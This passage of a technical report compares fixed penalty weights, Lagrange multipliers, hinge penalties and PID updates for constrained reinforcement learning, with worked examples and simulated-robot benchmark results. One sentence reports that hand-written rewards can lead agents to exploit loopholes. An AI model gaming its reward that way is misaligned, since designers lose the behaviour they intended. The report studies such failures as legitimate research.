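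These environments are small grids in which the agent can learn exactly which moves break a rule. On a real road, nearly every manoeuvre carries some risk, so an agent that ranks safety strictly above task reward would favour staying parked. Estimation errors make this worse, because if the agent's estimates of violations for two equally safe actions differ by 0.001, it discards one without considering its task reward. An agent whose estimates are always slightly wrong may rarely compare rewards.

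Strict ranking can be too strict, so the thesis adds a tolerance margin that keeps any action whose expected violations are within a set distance of the minimum. Suppose one action earns 10 points with no expected violations, another earns 15 with 0.2, and a third earns 20 with 1. Strict ranking selects the first action, while a margin of 0.3 allows the second. In a test with a margin of one violation, the taxi cut across a forbidden stretch of pavement and earned more than the strict agent.

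Using a margin means choosing a number again, but this number is easier to interpret than λ because it is measured in violations and doesn't depend on the scale of the task reward. The margin applies to each decision separately, though, so small tolerances can add up over an episode.

### A case with no workable range

Even when reward is bounded and the designer knows every policy, there may also be no fixed weight that makes the desired policy optimal, because of how reward trades off against violations. Suppose the idle policy earns 0 points with 0 violations, the careful policy earns 3 points with 1 violation, and the careless policy earns 10 points with 2 violations. The designer would accept one violation per episode and wants the careful policy.

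| λ | Idle | Careful | Careless | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | careless |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 2 | careless |
| 5 | 0 | −2 | 0 | idle and careless tie |
| 6 | 0 | −3 | −2 | idle |
| 8 | 0 | −5 | −6 | idle |

The careful policy beats idling only if λ is below 3, and beats the careless policy only if λ is above 7, so no value of λ makes it the best policy. As λ rises past 5, the best policy switches directly from careless to idle. A designer who tunes the weight by hand would therefore see the agent go from committing too many violations to doing nothing.

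The reason is visible if each policy is plotted as a point, with violations on the horizontal axis and task reward on the vertical axis. Policies with equal penalised scores lie on a straight line with slope λ, and the best policy is the last point this line touches as it slides upwards. That point is always on the upper edge of the convex hull, which has the shape of a string stretched over the top of the points. Here the edge runs straight from idle to careless and has a height of 5 at one violation. The careful policy, at 3, lies below the edge, so no weight selects it. In the original example, a straight line from idle to careless would have a height of only 0.5 at 0.1 violations. The careful policy, at 6, lies above that line and forms a corner of the edge, so some weights select it.

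A workable range thus requires diminishing returns from violations. In the original example, moving from idle to careful earns 60 points per violation, while moving from careful to careless earns only about 2.1 per additional violation. Here the first violation earns 3 points and the second earns 7, so whenever the first is worth its penalty, the second is too.

Judged by averages, the careful policy is inferior. If the agent flips a fair coin before each episode and follows the careless policy on heads and the idle policy on tails, it averages 5 points and 1 violation, which is 2 points more than the careful policy for the same average harm. A designer who cares only about averages should therefore prefer the coin flip, but not one who thinks two violations in the same episode are much worse than one in each of two episodes. That designer needs a score based on individual episodes, which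 experiments with games have explored. A Lagrange multiplier doesn't help either, because with a budget of one violation it would be pushed towards 5, where the careless and idle policies score the same.

Ranking with a threshold can select the careful policy because it doesn't trade task reward against violations at a fixed rate. If the designer rules out every policy with more than one violation and compares the remaining two by task reward, the careful policy ranks first, with 3 points to the other's 0.

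### Why a quadratic penalty never quite enforces a budget

A designer with a budget d could also penalize only violations above it. For a policy with average cost C, the excess is C − d, or zero if the policy is within budget. A hinge penalty is κ times the excess, and a quadratic penalty is κ times its square. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) explains that smooth penalties such as the quadratic typically match the original constrained problem exactly only as the coefficient κ goes to infinity. Certain penalties with a kink at the boundary can be exact at a finite coefficient, under additional conditions.

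Suppose the budget is one violation and the agent flips a coin to decide whether to play careless or idle, choosing the coin's bias. A fair coin uses the whole budget. Playing careless more often earns 5 extra points per extra violation, so exceeding the budget by e violations earns 5e extra points.

Under the quadratic penalty, the net gain from the excess is 5e − κe², which is highest at e = 2.5/κ. With κ = 10 the agent goes 0.25 violations over budget, with κ = 100 it goes 0.025 over, and with κ = 1,000 it goes 0.0025 over. The excess never reaches zero, because squaring makes the penalty for a small enough excess less than the reward, which remains 5 points per violation. The car sped by a small amount for the same reason, since its risk also grew with the square of the excess.

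Under the hinge penalty, the net gain is 5e − κe. If κ is above 5, this is negative for every excess, however small, so the agent stays within budget. At κ = 5, the agent breaks even. This threshold is also the optimal Lagrange multiplier for this budget. Belouadah and colleagues describe a general version of this result for P3O, a reinforcement learning method with a hinge penalty. In their version, the penalized problem has the same solutions as the constrained problem when the penalty coefficient is at least as large as the optimal multiplier.

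With a budget of zero violations, the hinge penalty is the same as the ordinary fixed penalty, since a policy can't commit fewer than zero violations. If some policy commits none, the sufficient weight of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues makes this penalty exact.

A finite coefficient is still hard to choose without knowing the multiplier. Belouadah and colleagues warn that setting the coefficient very high to be safe can magnify the noise in training updates and make agents overly conservative. An alternative is to add a Lagrange multiplier to the quadratic penalty, which gives an augmented Lagrangian. The multiplier supplies the penalty per violation that the quadratic lacks at the edge of the budget, so under suitable conditions a finite coefficient is enough. Training adjusts the multiplier, so the designer doesn't need to know its value in advance.

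## How a Lagrange multiplier sets the weight during training

A designer who uses a Lagrange multiplier decides how much harm to accept and leaves the price of a violation to training. With R(π) for a policy's average task reward and C(π) for its average cost, the constrained problem is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Nobody knows in advance which policies keep within the budget d, so training can't simply search among those. The usual approach moves the budget into the score, which gives the Lagrangian:

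L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

Multiplying out the Lagrangian gives the penalised objective plus λd. The λd term is the same for every policy, so at any given λ the Lagrangian ranks policies exactly as a fixed penalty of that size would, although λ can now change during training.

### Deriving the update

Suppose one player picks a policy to make L as high as possible, and an opponent then picks any λ from zero upwards to make L as low as possible. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L = R(π). The first player should therefore pick the policy within budget that has the most task reward, which is the solution to the constrained problem.

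Training reverses the order and picks λ first. D(λ) is the highest value of L that any policy reaches at that λ. For a compliant policy, the term −λ(C − d) is never negative, so D(λ) is at least the best compliant policy's task reward. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on a compliant policy's task reward, and the dual problem is to find the lowest of these bounds.

If λ rises a little, D changes by d − C times that amount, where C is the cost of the policy that is currently best. Raising λ therefore lowers D while the agent is over budget, and lowering λ does so while it is under. This gives the update:

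new λ = old λ + η × (measured cost − d), or 0 if that is negative

The step size η sets how far λ moves. With η = 0 the method is a fixed penalty.

The original three policies earn 0 points with 0 violations (idle), 6 with 0.1 (careful) and 10 with 2 (careless). With d = 0.1, η = 1 and λ starting at 0.5, the careless policy is best at first. It exceeds the budget by 1.9, so λ rises to 2.4. The careful policy is then best, and its violations equal the budget, so λ stays at 2.4, inside the workable range. If λ had started at 100, the agent would have idled at first, whereas a fixed penalty of 100 would have kept it idle permanently. Idling is under budget by 0.1, so λ would have dropped by 0.1 at each update and fallen below 60 after about 400 updates, when the agent would have switched to the careful policy.

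This assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the current λ before the next update. A real agent improves gradually, so its measured cost partly reflects older weights. If λ changes too fast, it keeps rising in response to violations that the last increase would have stopped once the agent adapted. Convergence proofs therefore require λ to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the agent may then go through many over-budget policies before the penalty takes full effect.

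SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a safe reinforcement learning library, shows typical settings: a budget of 25, a starting λ of 0.001, a step size of 0.035 and one update per epoch (one round of collecting episodes and training on them). In its example the agent's cost is 50, so the plain rule would raise λ by 0.035 × (50 − 25) ≈ 0.88. SafePO instead uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales its steps, so the first increase is only about 0.035 however far the cost exceeds the budget.

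### An example in which λ never settles

The outcome is different for the three policies with no workable range. The idle policy earns 0 points with 0 violations, the careful policy earns 3 points with 1 violation, and the careless policy earns 10 points with 2 violations. In this example, d = 1, η = 1, and λ starts at 0.5.

| Round | λ | Best policy | Cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | careless | 2 | 1.5 |
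| 2 | 1.5 | careless | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | careless | 2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | careless | 2 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | careless | 2 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 5.5 | idle | 0 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 4.5 | careless | 2 | 5.5 |

From round 5 on, λ alternates between 4.5 and 5.5, and the agent between careless and idle. The agent averages 5 points and 1 violation, which is exactly the budget. The careful policy never appears because it lies below the convex hull, so no λ makes it best. If training stops at λ = 4.5, the designer gets a careless agent, but one more update would make it idle.

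A smaller step size narrows the swings in λ, but the agent still switches between the same two policies. With η = 0.2, λ eventually alternates between 4.9 and 5.1, and the agent first idles after 23 updates instead of 5.

Unless λ is held at its floor of zero, its total rise is η times the total excess cost so far. If λ stays bounded, the total excess does too, and the average excess shrinks towards zero. Here the excesses never add up to more than 5, so after 1,000 updates the agent is at most 0.005 over budget on average.

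### Overshoot and PID control

Gradual learning adds another kind of oscillation. Because λ accumulates past excesses, it peaks just as the cost comes down to the budget. The cost then keeps falling, usually along with task reward, and λ starts to drop only once the cost is below the budget. λ eventually falls enough for the agent to resume the task, but it soon becomes too low and violations rise again. Over training, cost and λ form waves a quarter of a cycle apart. Stooke and colleagues saw overshoot or oscillation in most of the environments of Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks.

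Tight budgets make overshoot last longer. With d = 0.1, an agent that commits 2 violations per episode raises λ by 1.9η at each update, while an agent that commits none lowers it by only 0.1η, so it takes 19 updates without violations to undo one such increase. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem for an agent that must be safe with 99.9% probability. Even perfect safety is only 0.1 percentage points better than that target, so an overly large λ falls very slowly, and the policy stays over-cautious in the meantime. The paper's fix is to slow or stop the accumulation while the agent is far from the target, which is usually early in training.

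Stooke and colleagues treat the choice of λ as a control problem, like holding a room at a set temperature. The ordinary update is what engineers call integral control, since it responds only to accumulated error. Their proportional-integral-derivative (PID) update adds two terms:

λ = K_P × (C − d) + K_I × I + K_D × (rise in C since the last update), or 0 if that is negative

Here I is the running sum of C − d, never allowed below zero, and K_P, K_I and K_D are settings that the designer chooses. Suppose d = 1 and the cost falls steadily from 4 to 0. With K_I = 1 and K_D = 0, λ takes these values:

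| Cost | λ with K_P = 0 | λ with K_P = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 5 | 3 |

With the proportional term, λ is high while violations are happening and starts to fall before the cost comes back down to the budget. The derivative term raises λ whenever the cost is rising, even under budget, and has no effect when the cost is falling.

In the experiments, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation across a wide range of K_I. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillation, but λ then swung between extremes and the agent earned less reward.

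Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that PID control is hard to apply because it is sensitive to its three settings, so they prefer the augmented Lagrangian. But Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2026), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) Is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, show that updating λ with proportional and integral terms is equivalent to using an augmented Lagrangian, and they use this equivalence to derive guidance for tuning.

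### Dividing the learning signal by 1 + λ

Many implementations also rescale the signal used to update the policy. In each update, the agent learns from two signals, which measure how much better than expected an action was for task reward and how much worse it was for cost. SafePO's code subtracts λ times the cost signal from the task signal, then divides the result by 1 + λ. Stooke and colleagues and Peng and colleagues rescale in the same way to stop a large λ from causing huge, unstable policy updates.

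The division doesn't change which policy is best at a given λ, but it does change how fast the agent learns each thing. The task signal has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost signal a weight of λ/(1 + λ):

| λ | Weight on task | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

At λ = 99 the agent learns the task at about a hundredth of its normal speed, though the slowdown is smaller if the policy's optimiser rescales its own steps, as Adam does. If λ overshoots, the agent becomes too cautious and also makes almost no progress on the task until λ comes back down. The slowdown also complicates comparisons with fixed penalties. Subtracting 99 points per violation inside the reward function doesn't scale down the task reward, so the two agents can learn quite differently even at the same λ.

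### Zero duality gap

Solving the dual problem gives the lowest upper bound on what a compliant agent can earn, but even the best compliant policy may not earn that much. The difference is the duality gap. In the example without a workable range, with d = 1, the Lagrangian is λ for the idle policy, 3 for the careful one and 10 − λ for the careless one. The largest of these is lowest at λ = 5, where the bound is 5 points. If the agent must pick one of the three policies, it can earn at most 3 points within budget, so the gap is 2. If it may flip a coin between careless and idle, it averages 5 points and the gap is zero.

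*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this holds in general. For any two policies and any mixing proportion, a single randomised policy achieves the corresponding mixture of their average rewards and costs. The best achievable reward therefore shows diminishing returns as the budget grows, and its curve has no dips where a penalty weight could miss a desirable policy.

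The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, an agent free to use any randomised policy, and at least one policy that stays strictly under budget (Slater's condition). A neural network can represent only some policies, but Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting gap is small if the network can approximate every policy closely. When its action probabilities are off by at most ε, the discounted frequencies of states and actions are off by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 this bound is 100ε, so long-horizon tasks need a better approximation.

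The last condition rules out a budget of zero violations, since no policy commits fewer than zero. In the original example with d = 0 and η = 1, λ jumps from 0.5 to 2.5 and the agent becomes careful. But each further update adds 0.1, and nothing lowers λ. After about 575 more updates, λ passes 60 and the agent idles permanently. A designer who sets a budget of zero may therefore end up with an idle agent, as with an excessive fixed penalty, but later in training.

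The theorem also does not extend to every related problem. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a counterexample for agents that must stay within budget under the worst of several possible environments. In that counterexample, the duality gap disappears only when there is no uncertainty about the environment.

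### Why the right λ may not produce the right policy

A zero gap means that some λ gives the right value for the constrained problem, but training at that λ may not find the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an agent that monitors two rooms, reached from a hallway. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each room and otherwise as much time as possible in the hallway. From the hallway it can enter either room, and from a room it can stay or go back. An agent that chooses each move by a fair coin flip spends a third of its time in each place, which is optimal.

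Under the Lagrangian, each step in the hallway is worth 1 point and each step in a room is worth λ₁ or λ₂ points. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the hallway, the most it can. If one weight is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent stays in the corresponding room forever. The coin-flipping policy is among the best only when λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, but every policy ties there, including the one that never leaves the first room, so no fixed weights make the right behaviour the only optimal one.

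Their remedy is to give the agent the current λ as an input, along with its observations, and have it learn the best policy for every value of λ rather than for a single one. The updates to λ continue after training, while the agent works. If the agent has neglected the first room, that room's λ rises until the agent goes there. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe λ as a memory of how far the agent has fallen short. They prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one, and that the average task reward is below the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η.

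Ordinary multiplier training on the same problem also met the requirements on average, but the policy lagged behind the weights because the agent had to relearn its behaviour for each switch. One weight crossed 1 after about 382,000 rounds, and the policy switched only after about 390,000. An agent that takes λ as an input can switch at once.

Making up a shortfall later is what the designer wants for visits to a room, but it is less acceptable for ethical violations. The same scheme applied to the careless and idle policies would produce an agent that does harm, idles until λ has dropped, and then does harm again. Singh and colleagues' objection to averages applies fully to this behavior.

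### What the designer still has to choose

The main ethical choice is the size of the budget, because wherever violations earn reward, an agent trained with a multiplier tends to use the whole budget rather than leave a safety margin. Suppose the designer in the original example sets d = 0.5, although the careful policy needs only 0.1. While the agent is careful, it is under budget, so λ falls until carelessness becomes worthwhile again. The agent ends up careless in about one round in five and uses the whole 0.5.

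The step size and starting value determine how training approaches the final weight. Starting near zero works much like the gradual ramp for walking robots, because the agent learns the task before violations are penalized heavily. In the original example, while λ is between 2.1 and 5, a careless agent gains by learning to be careful but not yet by stopping. With d = 0.1, it has at most two updates in that interval if η = 1, and about 150 if η = 0.01. Starting near zero also means that the agent commits many violations early on, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be elsewhere.

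Some designers also cap λ so that it doesn't grow without limit when the agent can't meet the budget. If the cap is too low, λ rises to it and then acts as a fixed penalty that is too small. In the example without a workable range, λ has to reach about 5. Multiplying the task rewards by ten raises that to about 50, and a cap of 20 would then leave the agent careless for the rest of training.

### The case for constraints over fixed penalties

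In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. They address deep learning broadly, and their experiments are not in reinforcement learning.

In one example, a program must choose an angle between 0° and 90° that makes the cosine as small as possible while keeping the sine at or below 0.5. The answer is 30°. Adding c times the sine to the cosine as a penalty gives 90° for every c below 1 and 0° for every c above 1, so no value of c gives 30°. A Lagrange multiplier does reach 30°, but only with a well-damped proportional-integral update, because the plain update fails to converge here.

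This argument is weaker in reinforcement learning because randomised policies close the gap. Only the problem of ties in the monitoring example remains, and an ordinary multiplier doesn't produce a single good policy there either.

Their argument that a multiplier's step size is easier to tune than a fixed penalty carries over better, because a bad step size only gives a poor solution to the intended problem, while a bad penalty changes the problem. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers, spanning six orders of magnitude, first as fixed penalties and then as step sizes for a multiplier. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the average within one percentage point of the target, and none of the penalties did. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with the closest penalty. They concede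 that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well find a penalty that works.

They also make an argument about accountability, which seems the most important one for ethical penalties. Raising a budget from 0.01 violations to 0.1 is a visible decision that someone can contest, whereas lowering a penalty from 50 to 20 may have the same effect but looks like routine tuning. The driving audit supports this, since nobody reading "collision: −10" would guess that the penalty tolerated a crash in every six crossings.

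Some objections to setting the weight with a budget and a Lagrange multiplier are fair. A fixed penalty suits a mild preference with no natural threshold better than a budget does, the multiplier can oscillate or diverge, and a model that meets its budget in training may exceed it in use. Supporters of the method reply that fixed penalties don't solve that last problem either.

The best reply comes from work on the hinge penalty, though nobody seems to have presented it as a reply. That penalty is exact at any weight at or above the optimal multiplier, so the designer only needs a weight that is large enough, and the budget stays explicit. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) prove a version of this for each policy update and build a training method on it. While the agent is within budget, each update may use only a fraction of the remaining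 room. If the fraction is a half and the agent is 8 violations under budget, it may add 4, then 2, then 1, so it approaches the limit gradually.

This is consistent with Ramirez and colleagues, who explicitly exempt penalties on the excess from their criticism, and it means a designer can have a stated budget without a moving multiplier. A penalty on the excess still needs tuning, given Belouadah and colleagues' warning about very high coefficients. It also acts on the policy like a λ that jumps between zero (under budget) and its full value (over budget), so a large weight can cause abrupt swings of its own. Milosevic and colleagues themselves change the weight on a linear schedule during training.

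## Fixed weights and tuned multipliers on simulated control benchmarks

Most direct comparisons of fixed weights and Lagrange multipliers use simulated robots, because a simulator can count violations exactly and nobody is hurt while the agent learns. These tests usually penalize behavior such as motor strain or speeding, but the designer faces the same problem as with an ethical penalty.

### How fixed penalties fell out of favour

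Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained six simulated robots on movement tasks and asked each to keep its average motor torque below 25%. They compared four fixed weights with a multiplier. Here are the return and the torque for three of the robots:

| Weight | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,990 at 37.8% | 1,313 at 36.7% | 3,364 at 24.6% |
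| 0.00001 | 2,462 at 40.8% | 1,234 at 35.9% | 3,199 at 28.4% |
| 0.1 | −0.4 at 13.9% | 1,012 at 16.6% | 824 at 13.6% |
| 100 | −2.4 at 13.9% | 957 at 16.7% | 266 at 17.8% |
| Multiplier | 1,547 at 26.7% | 1,032 at 15.2% | 592 at 25.2% |

With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the Ant robot kept 77% of the return it earned without a penalty, while HalfCheetah earned nothing. Tessler and colleagues conclude that a weight that works in one domain can fail catastrophically in another.

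The comparison puts fixed weights at a disadvantage because the second and third weights differ by a factor of 10,000, and a weight between them might have worked well on HalfCheetah. The multiplier also finished slightly over the limit on three of the six robots. It did badly on Walker2d, where the agent without any penalty already met the limit and earned nearly six times as much reward. A multiplier should fall to zero when the limit isn't binding, so something other than the size of the final weight probably went wrong in training.

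Tessler and colleagues also prove that their method converges to a policy within the limit, assuming training can't get stuck at a policy that exceeds it. They justify this assumption for torque by noting that a robot applying no torque complies. The proof therefore guarantees compliance, but a motionless robot would also satisfy that guarantee.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) raises two objections to fixed penalties. First, a designer who knows how safe the agent should be cannot work out before training which weight will make it that safe. The indifference-point calculation helps only partly, since it compares working with idling and ignores every other policy. Second, even a weight that eventually leads to a safe policy does not limit harm during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a web page on the same work, illustrates the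 alternative with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The fine rises until the car meets an acceptable collision rate.

Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, which scores task reward and cost separately on 18 benchmark tasks, and tested several methods on it. To their surprise, plain Lagrangian methods outperformed Constrained Policy Optimization, a more elaborate method by Achiam and colleagues that calculates a new penalty coefficient at each update. The multiplier addresses their first objection better than their second, because the agent can still commit many violations early in training. For this reason, they recommend reporting the average cost over all of training.

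Fixed weights are harder to find when there are several rules. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Roy, Girgis and colleagues, is about video game characters whose designers want to forbid certain behaviours. Roy and colleagues argue that writing such preferences into a reward by hand takes several iterations and can lead the agent to exploit loopholes, so they give each constraint its own multiplier instead. The article later became a chapter of the thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

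Workable weights become harder to find as rules are added. Suppose a designer tries 25 weights for each rule, and 5 of the 25 work whatever the other weights are. Then 20% of the settings work with one rule, 4% with two, and 0.8% of 15,625 combinations with three. These figures are optimistic because penalties add up. The careful policy from the first example beats idling at any weight below 60. If it also broke two other rules as often as the first, and all three had the same weight, the limit would drop to 20.

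### What a simulated cost can stand for

Spoor and colleagues provide the most thorough comparison in the March 2026 version of their study. They used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In four (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), a small robot moves around a plane and must avoid certain areas or objects. In the other four (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant), a legged robot runs forward as fast as it can and incurs cost for breaking a speed limit.

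These tasks are a good test of whether a method can hold the cost at a chosen number, and of how much task reward it gives up to do so. They can't test whether the cost measures the right thing, since the simulator defines it. Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function. They reply that designers can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn rewards, and that a cost function may carry over between tasks better than a reward does. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. But even if the rule carries over, its weight may still have to change with every task, as it does in the experiments of Spoor and colleagues.

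Violations are also far more frequent in these simulations than most designers would tolerate for an ethical harm. Spoor and colleagues set budgets of 10 and 25 for the navigation tasks and 25 and 400 for the running tasks. Suppose instead that the budget is one harm per hundred episodes and that each update of λ uses 20 episodes. A policy exactly on budget would commit no harm in about 82% of these batches, so λ would usually drift down and occasionally jump. The updates would be right on average, but it would take many batches to distinguish a policy on budget from one that does twice the harm. Success at meeting a budget of 25 is therefore weak evidence that the method would work for such rare harms. Games that count moral violations are somewhat closer to this case.

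### What the slope of a frontier means

Spoor and colleagues first trained agents with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. They used 10 seeds for each weight and recorded the average return and cost over the last 5% of training. For each task, they plotted return against cost to get an empirical frontier, which estimates the best return achievable at each cost.

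The slope of the frontier is the extra return gained by allowing one more unit of cost. Tightening the budget slightly to reduce harm therefore sacrifices a lot of task reward where the frontier is steep and very little where it is flat. This means the same budget can be much more restrictive on one task than on another. Lowering the budget from 25 to 10 cut the return of the fixed-weight agents from 23.8 to 5.8 (76%) on Goal, but only from 45.2 to 43.4 (4%) on Circle.

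The slope can also vary within a task. Spoor and colleagues find that Button's frontier rises at a fairly constant rate, while Circle's is steep up to a cost of about 20 and then nearly flat. Hopper's frontier is steep below 25, flatter between 25 and 300, and steep again above 300.

The renewed steepness on Hopper probably comes from imperfect training or from the smoothing that Spoor and colleagues applied to the curves. No fixed weight selects a policy in a dip, so perfectly trained agents would trace a curve that only flattens as cost increases. An empirical frontier shows what a particular training method achieved, and better policies may exist above it.

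A sweep can also show that no weight works well. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that earned reward for creating or removing patterns and paid a penalty for side effects. On the removal task, the size of the penalty made little difference until λ reached about 0.35. Above that, performance fell quickly, and side effects dropped to near zero only after it had fallen. In between, the agent was both bad at the task and unsafe. The trade-off was much more gradual on the creation task, so a designer who had tuned the penalty there would have had no warning of the sudden drop in performance on the removal task.

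### Results at sixteen budgets

For each task and budget, Spoor and colleagues compared three ways of setting λ: the best fixed weight according to the sweep, the ordinary gradient update of a multiplier, and a PID update. These are some of the results, with the return first and the cost second:

| Task and budget | Fixed weight | Gradient update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 10 | 43.4 at 3.9 | 42.4 at 9.6 | 41.3 at 4.1 |
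| Circle, 25 | 45.2 at 4.75 | 41.8 at 19.9 | 46.1 at 23.4 |
| Goal, 10 | 5.8 at 8.5 | 6.6 at 9.1 | 22.3 at 27.5 |
| Button, 10 | 0.28 at 11.4 | 0.47 at 7.8 | 3.8 at 15.6 |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602 at 0.52 | 3,387 at 27.8 | 3,332 at 18.6 |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089 at 284 | 2,940 at 315 | 3,366 at 387 |

Among methods whose average cost is within budget, the gradient update has the highest return in seven of the sixteen cases, the PID update in six and the fixed weight in two. In the remaining case, Goal with a budget of 25, all three methods exceeded the budget.

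The gradient update met the budget most often, in 12 cases against 9 for each of the other two. Its largest overshoot was 2.75 on a budget of 25, whereas the PID update finished at 27.5 on Goal with a budget of 10.

The settings may explain that miss. Spoor and colleagues tested a single PID configuration, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. With these settings, an excess cost of 17 adds 0.0017 to λ at each update. If λ changes once per epoch, an excess of that size would raise it by about 3 over the run of 1,750 epochs, which is less than the 4.67 found in the sweep to be the right weight for this budget. The gradient update, with a step size of 0.035, would add about 0.6 per epoch under the plain rule. The proportional term was added to damp oscillation, but it has almost no effect at such a small setting. So these results are weak evidence against PID control in general.

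On Button with a budget of 10, the fixed-weight agent earned a return of 0.28 and the gradient-tuned agent earned 0.47. The upper end of the frontier is around 30, so both earned less than 2% of what an unrestrained agent earns. Both agents still accumulated considerable cost, and the fixed-weight agent exceeded its budget, so the low returns are probably due to the small budget rather than paralysis. Button's frontier rises slowly and steadily from near zero, so almost no task reward is available at a cost of 10, at least for agents trained this way. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing this task at budgets of 50 and 150. A better way of adjusting λ would not have helped much, and a designer who insisted on a budget of 10 would need a more capable agent or a different task.

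On Circle with a budget of 25, the fixed-weight agent incurred a cost of only 4.75, while the PID agent incurred 23.4. The PID agent wins by the benchmark's criterion because both agents comply and it has the higher return, but it earned only 2% more return for about five times the cost. If the cost were harm to people, most designers would surely prefer the fixed-weight agent. Multipliers tend to use nearly the whole budget, as this one did. A designer could get the safer agent from a multiplier by setting a budget of 5, but would have to know the frontier between return and cost to realise that 5 was enough for nearly the same return.

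On Ant with a budget of 25, the fixed weight gave the lowest cost of the three methods, 0.52, and a return of −2,602. The return varied widely across seeds, with a standard deviation of 6,697. Spoor and colleagues do not explain the negative return. Judged by cost alone, these would be the safest Ant agents in the comparison, although they failed at the task. Cost therefore has to be reported alongside return, because a low cost can accompany a training failure.

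Averaging over seeds also hides how far a single agent can exceed the budget, and a designer deploys only one. The PID agents on Button averaged a cost of 24.85 against a budget of 25, with a standard deviation of 8.39. If the runs were spread evenly around that average, about half exceeded the budget. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. A stricter limit would make compliance more likely but reduce return by an amount that depends on the slope of the frontier. The reduction would be small on Circle and very large on Goal.

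### What the fixed weight cost to find

The fixed weights had an advantage in this comparison because they were chosen using a cost curve that no designer has before training. Spoor and colleagues picked each weight where the sweep's cost curve crossed the budget, then trained new agents with it. Most of the chosen weights lie between those in the sweep, so they must have come from the smoothed curve. The weight for Hopper at a budget of 400 is 0.07, which is below the lowest weight in the sweep.

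Even so, the new agents went over budget in seven of the sixteen cases and stayed far below it in others. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of these misses to smoothing. The shape of the trade-off may also contribute. Raising the weight on Circle from 0.8 to 1.07 lowered the cost only from 4.75 to 3.91, while agents at the other end of the frontier reached costs of around 200. If cost changes abruptly over a small range of weights and hardly at all elsewhere, it is hard to find a fixed weight that gives a cost of exactly 25.

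The right weight also varied widely. At a budget of 25, it ranged from 0.73 for Push to 4.33 for Button. On Hopper, it fell from 1.11 to 0.07 when the budget rose from 25 to 400. The weight varied this much even though Spoor and colleagues rescaled the penalty's share of each update, so it could well vary more with ordinary reward functions. The training algorithm matters too. In a preliminary test on Circle with a different algorithm, SAC, the frontier had a different shape and a less favourable trade-off. Booth and colleagues found the same kind of dependence in their grid world.

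The whole study took 2,480 training runs, 2,000 of them for the sweep. Each run took about 23 hours on one processor core. For a single task, the sweep's 250 runs come to 5,750 core-hours, or about 15 days on a 16-core machine. Ten runs with a multiplier take 230 core-hours, or a little over half a day on the same machine.

The multiplier is clearly the better choice for a designer who already knows the budget. The sweep, however, shows how much task reward would be lost at each budget. On Button, it would have shown that a budget of 10 was hopeless, and on Circle, that a budget of 5 sacrificed almost no reward. A designer could get most of that information from a much coarser sweep, say five weights with three seeds each, and then use a multiplier to meet the chosen budget.

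### A heating system with three kinds of safeguard

Projection is an alternative to a multiplier or a fixed weight. It replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one, and it requires a model that predicts which actions will cause a violation. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) compared all three methods on a simulated heating and ventilation system. The controller had to keep every room within a comfortable temperature range while using little energy and emitting little carbon. Its score was a weighted sum of discomfort (0.6), energy cost (0.2) and carbon emissions (0.2), and lower was better.

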